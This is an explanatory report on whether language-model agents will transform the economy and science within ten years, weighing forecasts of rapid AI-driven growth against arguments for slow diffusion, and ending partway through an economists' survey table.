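# Whether language-model agents will transform the economy and science within ten years

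## What "transformative" means and what an agent is

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and uses them to write new text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Earlier systems answered a single question, but developers have since connected the models to web browsers, code editors and other software so that they can work through a job in many steps. These newer systems are called agents. They write and repair software, search the scientific literature and operate other programs. People disagree widely about how much agents will change. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports forecasts that AI will add anywhere from 0.1 to 30 percentage points to annual economic growth over a decade. Much of that spread is disagreement about facts, but people in the debate also use "agent"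 and "transformative" to mean quite different things.

### From a language model to an agent

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on AI, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers feed the network an immense amount of internet text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network predicts the next word badly. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then makes the model usable. Developers show it examples of good answers and reward outputs that human raters prefer. For mathematics and code, they also reward outputs that pass an automatic check. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which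 takes more computing time per question and has helped most in fields where a program or a person can check each step.

The result is a program that turns text into text. It cannot open a file or send an email on its own. An agent also needs software around the model, which engineers call scaffolding or a harness. The harness gives the model a goal and a list of tools. The model writes a request to use a tool, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from the longer text with its next request. To fix a fault in a program, for instance, an agent might open a file, run the tests, read the error message, change a line and run the tests again, continuing until they pass or the harness stops it. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) writes in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* that an agent "runs tools in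 a loop to achieve a goal". Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, uses nearly the same wording in its guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents*.

The loop is limited by the context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once. A job of several hours can produce far more text than fits, and the model's recall of what is in the window gets worse as the window fills. Anthropic describes one remedy, in which the model summarises the work so far and starts afresh from the summary. An agent can also keep notes in files outside the window and read them back later. Claude kept tallies this way over thousands of steps of a Pokémon game, and carried on from its notes after each context reset. For large jobs, a lead agent can hand parts of the work to sub-agents, each starting with an empty window. A sub-agent may use tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of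 words) and return a summary of one or two thousand.

None of these remedies changes the model's weights. An agent with good notes is like a capable temp with a thorough handover file, but still some way from an employee with a year in the job. People who doubt that agents can do most jobs emphasize this difference.

In business, "agent" often means a replacement for an employee. Willison objects that software cannot take responsibility for its actions the way an employee can. A definition also should not settle in advance whether agents will replace workers, since that is one of the questions in dispute.

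### Automation and assistance

An agent automates a task when it does the task itself and a person at most hands it over and checks the result. It assists when a person does the task faster or better with its help, which economists tend to call augmentation. The same agent can do both. For example, a lawyer may have it review one contract completely and use it only to find precedents for another. The distinction is less clear when checking the result takes nearly as long as doing the task, because the agent has then automated very little.

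Assistance raises the output of existing workers, while automation comes closer to adding workers. Tom Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) shows why this difference matters with an example about laptops. Giving a billion good laptops to the workers who would gain most from them raises output, and another billion still helps somewhat. Once there are ten billion, the next billion does almost nothing, because there aren't enough people to use them. If AI systems could do any work that a person does with a laptop, the number of people would no longer set that limit.

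### How large a change

The term "transformative AI" gained currency through a foundation, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), which wanted to talk about the most consequential kinds of AI without first settling whether machines would think as people do. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that sets off a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed version, which AI could satisfy in any one of these ways:

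- It could do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing some technology that goes on to drive a transition of that size.
- It could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages.
- It could itself be the technology that drives the transition, as with very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons.

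In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser found that most people who read the short definition of transformative AI imagine a smaller change than it describes. He blamed loose talk of a "fourth industrial revolution". He charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history, and they changed far more after the first industrial revolution than after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

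Other writers legitimately use the word for smaller changes. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) proposes a graded scale. Every grade requires practically irreversible change, which no motivated group could undo even with the knowledge and resources to try. "Narrowly transformative" AI would have this effect mainly in one domain, as nuclear weapons did in warfare. "Transformative" AI would reach most important parts of life and raise productivity throughout the economy, as electricity did. "Radically transformative" AI would alter the long-run measures of human progress, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Karnofsky's "transformative" therefore matches the top grade. An economist who calls AI transformative because it resembles electricity may expect the same future as a forecaster who denies that it will be transformative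 because it will only resemble electricity. From here on, this report uses the word in Karnofsky's sense.

An industrial revolution is hard to date even in hindsight, so forecasters have looked for a numerical threshold. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) uses 30% annual growth in gross world product, the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year. The rate since 1900 has been about 3%. Davidson calls the faster rate explosive growth, and his colleague Ajeya Cotra set her threshold for transformative AI at 20 to 30%. The 30% figure has some historical basis. In the data Davidson used, world growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, so 30% would be another tenfold increase. But the early figures are very uncertain, and output per person in the richest countries has grown at a steady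 2% or so a year for about 150 years, with no sign of a new acceleration.

Growth of 30% a year is a demanding threshold for "transformative", since even several years of 10% growth in the world economy would be unprecedented. A sensible definition is sustained growth at several times the current rate, with 10% a year near the lower end and 30% clearly qualifying.

A growth threshold also differs from Karnofsky's detailed definition because it measures economic growth, while two parts of his definition concern what AI can do. A system that can do half of the world's paid work could exist for some years before economic growth increased.

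Science needs its own definition of "transformative", because discoveries can matter enormously before they show up in output. Karnofsky had in mind AI that reads the literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments, and so speeds up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did, or technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Davidson's version is ten years' worth of progress every year across areas such as engineering, the life sciences and agriculture. At that pace, the electrification of Britain and the United States, which ran from 1880 to 1950, would have taken seven years. Karnofsky allows that faster progress in a few very important fields might be enough, whereas Davidson requires a tenfold rise overall, even if some field such as fundamental physics moves no faster than before. Nobody has a measure of discovery as good as gross world product is for output, so any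 verdict on science is a matter of judgement. Striking results in one subject would not be enough unless they led to much wider progress.

### What growth rates mean over ten years

Growth compounds, so modest differences in the yearly rate turn into very large ones over a decade.

| Growth per year | Output after ten years (start = 1) | Time to double | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.22 | 35 years | Output per person in the richest countries since 1900 |
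| 3.5% | 1.41 | 20 years | The United States in the computer boom of the 1990s |
| 10% | 2.6 | 7 years | No precedent for sustaining it in a developed economy |
| 30% | 13.8 | Under 3 years | Davidson's explosive growth |

The comparison with the 1990s comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey of economists, AI experts and experienced forecasters that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The last ten-year period in which American economic growth averaged more than 3.5% was 1992 to 2001. Total factor productivity growth rose by about 0.6 percentage points during the boom of the late 1990s.

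Total factor productivity is output per combined unit of labour and capital. A firm that doubles its staff and machines and makes twice as many goods has not raised its total factor productivity. To estimate total factor productivity growth, economists take the growth of output and subtract the growth of labour and capital, each weighted by its share of national income. Suppose output grows by 3%, capital by 3% and hours worked by 1%, and that labour receives 60% of income and capital 40%. Total factor productivity has then grown by 3 − (0.4 × 3) − (0.6 × 1), or 1.2%. Economists usually use this remainder to measure technical progress. One of the most celebrated technologies of the last century added 0.6 percentage points a year to it.

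These figures let us distinguish three claims that are often confused. AI can be useful and still barely change the figures in the table. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from an institute at Anthropic, describes a "modest" scenario in which output in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would have been without AI. In an economy the size of the United States, that is several hundred billion dollars a year.

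AI's economic effect could also be as large as that of the 1990s computer boom. In March 2023, Goldman Sachs forecast that AI would add 1.5 percentage points to annual growth (listed in Cunningham 2025, *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*). Added to a base of 2%, this gives the 3.5% row, and an economy about 16% larger after ten years than it would be with 2% growth. The median economist in the Forecasting Research Institute survey expected the same 3.5% even if AI outperforms all humans at many tasks by 2030.

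A transformative effect is much larger. In the "extreme" scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and the economy grows 15% a year. They don't assign a probability to any of their scenarios.

### From test results to growth

Someone can expect agents to outperform people at many tasks and still forecast 3.5%. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that AI researchers usually forecast when an ability will first exist, while economists forecast when its effects will appear across society. The ability has to be deployed in ordinary products and workflows before those effects appear, so AI could reach human level by 2030 and still have no major effect on jobs until 2045.

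For agents a slightly finer division helps. Usefulness has to pass through five links before it becomes growth:

1. Ability on tests. The agent succeeds on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.
2. Acceptable real work. A client or employer would take the agent's output and use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the common finding that test results overstate practical value.
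3. Adoption. Firms, laboratories and public bodies make agents part of how they operate.
4. Productivity. The adopters get more output from the same labour and capital, after paying for checking, correction and reorganisation.
5. Growth. Gains on particular tasks add up to faster growth of the whole economy, which depends on how far the tasks that agents leave untouched hold back the rest.

The links are much the same for science, with findings that hold up instead of acceptable work and the pace of discovery instead of economic growth.

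Suppose agents can do or speed up 40% of all work, measured by cost, firms use them for half of that work, and using them cuts its cost by a quarter. Multiplying these numbers gives a rough estimate of the fall in total costs, 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 5%. Over ten years that is about half a percentage point a year, which is respectable but far from transformative. A better benchmark score changes the total only if it changes one of the three numbers.

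People in this debate disagree about which steps hold in the chain from test results to economic growth. Those who expect transformation think every step holds, and that agents which speed up AI research will strengthen the early steps within a few years. Many economists who expect moderate change accept the claims about agents' abilities but see obstacles in adoption and in the last step to growth. Critics of the agents themselves doubt the earlier step from tests to real work, because they think most jobs need abilities that agents lack.

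The period runs from December 2026 to the end of 2036. Karnofsky's 2016 forecast, which gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance within twenty years, also ends in 2036. Ten years is short by the standards of earlier technologies. Sarma and colleagues note that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, but rebuilding a firm around agents is a much larger change than using a chatbot.

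A ten-year average can also hide when growth speeds up. If the world economy grew at 2% for seven years and then at 30% for three, output at the end of 2036 would be about 2.5 times its starting level, close to the result of steady 10% growth. The growth figures would have shown nothing unusual through 2033. The rate that growth reaches and holds by 2036 is therefore a better test than the ten-year average, and for most of the period, evidence about the earlier links matters more than the growth figures.

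## The case for transformation within ten years

Most of the people who expect AI to transform the economy or science rely on the same basic argument, though they disagree about where the change will begin. It has four premises:

1. Agents' abilities are growing exponentially, so the amount of work an agent can do alone multiplies by a roughly constant factor each year.
2. Those abilities carry over from tests to real work.
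3. Firms, laboratories and governments will use agents for that work at scale, within years and not decades.
4. Work on that scale brings growth of 10% a year or more, or a comparable jump in the pace of discovery.

Each premise answers to different evidence:

| Premise | Evidence that tests it |
|---|---|
| 1. Exponential growth in ability | Trends in benchmark scores and in the chips, data and research effort behind them; measurements of how far AI speeds up AI research |
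| 2. Carry-over to real work | Results on messy tasks compared with tidy ones; trials in which agents complete paid projects; studies of abilities that most jobs need, such as learning from experience |
| 3. Deployment at scale | Adoption surveys; the output of workers and firms that use agents; the speed at which earlier technologies spread |
| 4. Very fast growth or discovery | Economic models of partial automation; the pace of discovery in sciences that already use agents heavily |

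All four premises have to hold. Someone who gives each an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion about a 41% chance. Forecasts that seem to support the whole argument often cover only its first half. In Dwarkesh Patel's February 2026 interview *We are near the end of the exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei gave a 90% chance that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" would arrive within ten years, but he was much less sure how soon it would earn money.

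### Starting with AI research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, expects the change to begin inside the AI companies. Agents take over the coding and then the choice and analysis of experiments. Research speeds up, better models arrive sooner, and those models do better research. The group follows this process through three milestones:

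- With an automated coder, a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- With a superhuman AI researcher, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without it.
- Top-expert-dominating AI beats the best human experts at virtually every task and could do all white-collar work.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents a scenario with specific dates, in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. It predicts that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade will exceed that of the Industrial Revolution.

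Amodei expects a smoother version of the same feedback loop. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) defines "powerful AI" as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to do anything a remote worker can do through a computer, and able to work alone for days or weeks. Millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei thinks this could be close because of scaling laws, the finding that AI systems get predictably better at nearly every measurable mental skill as developers add computing power and training tasks. He told Patel that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's work by 15 to 20% overall, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, reported that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and attributed most of the gain to AI.

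Amodei's argument that AI's abilities will lead to economic growth relies on a second exponential, the spread of AI through the economy. Anthropic's revenue grew from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to nearly $10 billion in 2025. He calls adoption "extremely fast, but not instant". A large company has to get a new tool past its lawyers and security staff, and its leaders then have to explain to managers two levels down why it is worth $50 million. Amodei guesses that trillions of dollars in revenue would follow powerful AI within one or two years, or five at most.

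Because of that uncertainty, he buys less computing power than the trend in revenue would suggest. If Anthropic bought computing power for 2027 on the assumption of $1 trillion in revenue and took in $800 billion, he says, it would go bankrupt.

Amodei has given slightly different figures for the resulting growth. Ojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* reports a sustained 10 to 20% a year from Amodei's January essay, while *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, by the economists Moll and Imas (2026), cites 10 to 15% from an interview the next month. Moll and Imas think 4 to 5% is a better baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. Growth anywhere in Amodei's range counts as transformative if it lasts. At 15% a year, an economy doubles in about five years.

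Amodei made an earlier and bolder claim about science in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), where he suggested that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. That matches the tenfold acceleration in Davidson's definition, but only for those fields, not for technology as a whole. Amodei also thought a doubling of life expectancy to 150 would be "on trend", since it had nearly doubled in the twentieth century. He described the essay's claims as educated guesses.

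The remaining doubt he described to Patel matters most for this claim. He is very confident about tasks whose results a program can check, such as coding, and a little less confident about work like planning a mission to Mars or making a discovery on the scale of CRISPR, the gene-editing technique. A tenfold acceleration of biology would need many such discoveries. Cures also take time to reach people. Covid vaccines took a year and a half to distribute, and polio survives in a few places half a century after a vaccine became available.

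### Starting with ordinary work

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett agree that AI will eventually bring explosive growth, but they think Amodei has the main source of it wrong. They made their case in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, which names him as a holder of the view they reject. (Both later founded a company, Mechanize, with Tamay Besiroglu, who shares their outlook, to work towards automating jobs.)

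They start from the small share of past growth that came from formal research. American output per unit of labour grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Private research and development accounted for roughly 0.2 percentage points of that, and they credit publicly funded research with about the same amount, so research produced about a fifth of the growth. Around half came from giving workers more capital, such as machines and buildings, and the rest from things like better management and learning on the job.

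The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. A 1% increase in labour raises output by about 0.6%, and Erdil and Barnett think the effect of 1% more research is around a fifth of that. Even if research drove all technical progress, they put its effect at only 0.3%. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in research effort would raise output about fourfold, while a hundredfold increase in labour would raise it about sixteenfold, if nothing else changed. Erdil and Barnett accept that AI used only for research would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but they expect automating labour in general to make growth perhaps ten times faster than today, or more.

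They also argue that research jobs are hard to automate completely. They took 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that six needed only abstract reasoning. Only one of the five most important tasks was in that group. The others involve handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples or directing studies. An AI system that could do all of that could already do the work of estate agents and IT staff, so they expect several visible waves of job losses before science accelerates greatly.

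Medical science suits their argument better than AI research does, because AI research takes place almost entirely on computers and companies have every reason to automate it early. They argue separately that AI research needs chips for experiments as well as ideas, and that the feedback loop will soon stall if extra ideas are a poor substitute for chips. They wrote this before METR looked inside Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, quotes METR as finding no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months, but also as warning that it had changed its mind about this several times. METR's finding weakens their argument about AI research but doesn't affect their figures on the wider economy.

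The two camps also differ widely on timing. The AI Futures Project expects the decisive step in 2027. In February 2026 Amodei had a 50/50 hunch that powerful AI was one to three years away. Erdil and Barnett name no year but advise people to plan for AI to take over jobs "incrementally over several years or even decades". Part of that range lies beyond 2036, so a reader can accept their whole argument and still doubt that a transformation will happen within ten years.

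### How the forecasts have turned out

*AI 2027* describes superintelligence arriving in 2027, which its authors considered the single most likely year. Their medians (the dates they thought equally likely to prove too early or too late) were somewhat later, though many readers got the impression that they simply expected it in 2027. In an AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the authors, explains that the schedule was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing.

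Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own group's forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that progress on the scenario's numerical measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, so changes it placed within 12 months were taking about 18. A preliminary update in July raised the figure to about 75%. The group had expected the best model to score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, by mid-2025, but it scored 74.5%. At the end of 2025 the speed-up of AI research was also behind schedule, although OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion. This was an awkward result for a theory in which transformation begins with faster AI research.

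The forecast dates moved as well, first later and then earlier. In November 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic, wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that even Kokotajlo now thought human-level AI would probably not arrive this decade. A month later, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's old model had. Kokotajlo then moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By August he gave an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

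In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, dated 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier again. They all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development, and they gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Their biggest single reason was METR's report on Anthropic. From it they calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level reached five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Less than three months before the update, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of that much acceleration by November below 4%.

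They checked the new date in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in "research taste" (skill at choosing which experiments to run) gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on the automation of its research gave late 2027, and employees' reports of how much faster they worked gave mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave February 2027.

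This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because most of the methods draw on the same few data series from one company. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old pace, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lifland and colleagues could not say with confidence why their model had been so wrong. Mowshowitz, who takes the danger of a rapid takeoff very seriously, argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat below 50%.

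Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made a narrower forecast, about time horizons, and had to correct it sooner. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it can complete about half the time, measured by how many hours a human expert would need. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours. Cotra guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 40 as the upper end of her main range. The long-run trend implied a little under 20. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. The estimate was very rough, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, but the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least some of the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative and raised it to over 100 hours, while doubting that METR could build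 tasks long enough to check. In November, after reading METR's report, she wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

A correct forecast of what AI can do can still mislead people about its effects, as two of Amodei's predictions show. In 2023 he told Patel that within three years it would be hard to tell an AI system from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel agrees that this came true, but he had assumed that such a system would also automate large parts of white-collar work, and it had not. In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would soon write 90% of code. He says it now does at Anthropic and many of its customers, but that this is a very weak criterion and a long way from needing 90% fewer engineers.

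Anthropic officially predicted that powerful AI would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. A researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research made this prediction more precise in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* and gave it a chance of around 6%. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, written in June, Amodei (2026) considered powerful AI likely if scaling laws held for another year or two, which points to mid-2027 or mid-2028. According to Exame's *A IA pode ficar mais inteligente que os humanos* (2026), he wrote on 25 November that it may sometimes make sense to slow or suspend adoption so that workers have time to adapt.

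Forecast dates have moved both earlier and later, and few of the important forecasts can be checked yet, which Sarma and colleagues list as a basic weakness of the field. They also find that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all shifted towards earlier dates, which is better evidence than a change in any one group's forecast. Even so, in the latest large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, well outside the ten-year window.

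### Can the trend be extended?

The main objection to these forecasts is that they extrapolate from the wrong data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the benchmark trends with figures that OpenAI and Google released in 2026 on how their own staff use AI. Real research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, and he finds that the ones agents can complete are much shorter. The length of tasks that agents could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied, so the gap between benchmark and real tasks is widening. Naam had little data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration. The two findings may also be compatible, because METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks.

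Defenders of the trend reply that people have announced its end many times. Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology*, in a passage Lockwood quotes, that every few months the public decides AI is "hitting a wall", while its abilities keep rising smoothly. Evidence from the past year gives him some support. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, calculated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. Its best guess was that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 because companies would run out of room to expand reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for success. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that progress on well-specified tasks sped up instead.

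This is a good answer to people who think progress has stopped, but a weaker one to Naam, who accepts that benchmark scores are climbing and disputes what they measure. It does not refute Marcus either, since the AI Futures Project has changed its forecast but the events it forecasts have not happened. According to the essay, continued growth in computing power at the present rate would also cost trillions of dollars after about 2030, a limit that past success does not remove.

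Naam's point matters for a forecast of transformation by 2027 but hardly matters for one by 2036. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, a time horizon that doubles every three and a half months reaches 2,000 hours, about a working year, in spring 2028. If it doubles every seven months, the long-run rate, it gets there in mid-2030, still well before 2036.

If agents can manage only one hour on messy work today, they would need eleven doublings, one every eleven months, to reach a working year by the end of 2036. But they may not need to reach a full year. Cotra points out that projects lasting months usually break down into pieces of a few weeks or less, which some agents could plan and others carry out. If 80 hours were enough, a doubling every 19 months would be fast enough. She doubts that dividing projects this way would work completely, because people on long projects benefit from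 an understanding of the whole that written records don't fully capture, and splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

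## The case for slow and moderate change

Even if the trends hold and an agent can finish software tasks by 2030 that would take a person a working year, many economists could still expect nothing transformative before 2037. Firms would first have to find uses for such an agent, learn when to trust it and rearrange their work around it. These steps took decades with earlier technologies. The best-known version of this argument comes from the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor.

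### Why ability spreads slowly

In the April 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between the invention of new methods, such as large language models, the development of products that use those methods, and the spread of the products through the economy. Narayanan illustrates the stages with coding in a set of slides with the same title. The language model is the invention, and an AI code editor is the product. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps for themselves. Society adapts last, perhaps to software that fits each person's needs exactly.

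Different factors limit the speed of each stage. Invention can stall when researchers concentrate on the same ideas, as they did during the decades when they neglected neural networks. Narayanan and Kapoor don't rely much on this limit, however, and say their argument would hold no matter how quickly methods improved.

The harm done by mistakes limits how fast products can improve. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, and losing a game harmed no one. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, as better software let them drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data, but this took more than two decades. Each round put people at risk, so developers could make it only slightly larger than the last. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similarly slow progress in every safety-critical field. Much office work falls between chess and driving.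 A wrong travel booking is far less serious than a crash, but it still costs enough that a firm won't let an agent learn by making thousands of them.

Firms also don't write down much of what their staff know, so an agent can't learn it by reading. Developers may have to repeat the learning process in each industry, and in each organisation for complex work, while privacy rules keep them from pooling the data.

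The last limit is how fast organisations can change. The two writers rely on historical evidence here, especially the factories that gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned them. They also argue that once a machine can do a task, the task becomes cheap and people move to work that machines can't yet do. They therefore doubt that a large part of the economy will ever become automatable all at once. This argument assumes that people will keep finding such work, but Erdil and Barnett expect that to stop being true.

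"Normal" is a confusing label because it covers electricity and the internet. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Mounk told Narayanan that anything on the scale of electricity still seems rather abnormal. Narayanan agreed that AI should be taken seriously, and he also compared it to electricity and the industrial revolutions. So he and Kapoor may well think that AI will be transformative in Karnofsky's sense. They disagree with Amodei and Kokotajlo about whether the transformation will take years or decades.

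### The argument in 2026

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework with newer evidence, some of it about reliability. An agent that scores 70% on a test might succeed at the same 70% of tasks every time, so a firm can safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on any task, so someone has to check everything. None of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguishes between these cases. The team separately measured agents' consistency, how well they handle small changes in their surroundings, how well they detect their own failures and how much damage those failures do. Across about two years of models from three leading companies, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

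He concludes that for now a customer can have an agent with any two of three qualities: it is general-purpose, it works in high-stakes settings, and it works without a person in charge. He hopes reliability will improve.

His main test case is software engineering, because engineers adopted agents early. He divides the job into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that someone can answer for and maintain. Agents speed up the coding, which he says was only about a third of the work. If that third took no time and nothing else changed, a team would finish in two-thirds of the time, a productivity gain of 50%. Employers would welcome that, but they would still need far more than a tenth of their engineers. Amodei's remark about 90% of code supports the same point, though he is on the other side of the debate.

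The division between work that AI shrinks and work that it doesn't may not last, however. Narayanan puts testing and maintenance in the second group, but agents already run tests and repair faults. He thinks the deciding and delivering parts of the job are growing as the coding part shrinks. He may be right, but only if agents stay poor at deciding and delivering.

In the keynote, Narayanan also said the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. This is a weaker claim than the one in the original Knight First Amendment Institute essay, whose argument was meant to hold despite any speed-up in methods. Narayanan reduces the difference by denying that self-improvement would automatically produce humanlike AI, superintelligence, or an AI that does most jobs. He expects it might greatly improve things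 a program can check, such as speed and efficiency. Creativity is different because nobody knows how to test it well, and new medical treatments would still need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years.

METR's later findings at Anthropic are compatible with this, because the acceleration concerns well-specified tasks. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor also list an August essay of theirs on early evidence that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. That evidence consists of two case studies, which is thin support for a claim so important to their position.

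It is hard to say what would prove Narayanan and Kapoor wrong. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they complained that people had warmed to their thesis because GPT-5 was a disappointment, and said a single product shouldn't change anyone's view of the trajectory of AI. By the same reasoning, an impressive model is no evidence against them. Narayanan says the economic potential of AI already exists and no longer depends on what the next model can do, so only evidence about use could refute him, such as hospitals and banks handing important work to unsupervised agents within a few years. He guesses that removing the remaining barriers might take "a couple of decades", which would make 2036 about the halfway point, and a good deal could have changed by then.

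### Acemoglu's reasons

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT and a Nobel laureate, also expects little growth from AI, but his reasons depend much more on what AI can do. The Forecasting Research Institute summarises his 2024 paper as arguing that most tasks AI could affect are low in value, cannot yet be automated reliably, or both. Firms automate a task only when it is profitable to do so, and he thinks this will be true of few tasks soon. He estimates that the resulting gain in total factor productivity will be less than a tenth of a percentage point a year.

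Acemoglu distinguishes tasks that are easy for AI to learn from tasks that are hard to learn. In a hard-to-learn task, the right action depends on a lot of context, and an AI system has no clear measure of success to learn from. He expects AI to help least with these tasks, so trials on easier work overstate the gains for the whole economy.

The first of these reasons is less convincing now, because Acemoglu was judging the AI of 2024 and agents can now do much longer tasks, at least in software. The argument about hard-to-learn tasks has held up better. Even Amodei is less confident about work that no program can check, and Narayanan has similar doubts about creativity.

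### What economists forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey shows how widely economists share this outlook. Its final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy organisations), 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Participants spent an average of eight hours on the survey. The researchers invited some of the world's best-known economists, including Nobel laureates, but only two of them are in the final sample. Most of the other economists in the sample work on economic growth and technology or on AI.

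Participants first gave the chance that each of three scenarios would best describe AI at the end of 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, write high-quality novels and manage complex business roles. Largely autonomous laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, robots do the dishes as quickly as people, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
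- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It outperforms every freelance software engineer and could run a company as well as a competent chief executive.

The scenarios describe only what AI is able to do, and an ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% probability, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The researchers then asked for growth forecasts, both overall and assuming the rapid scenario comes true.

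| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid AI by 2030 | US growth in the late 2040s | The same, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 62% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 59% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

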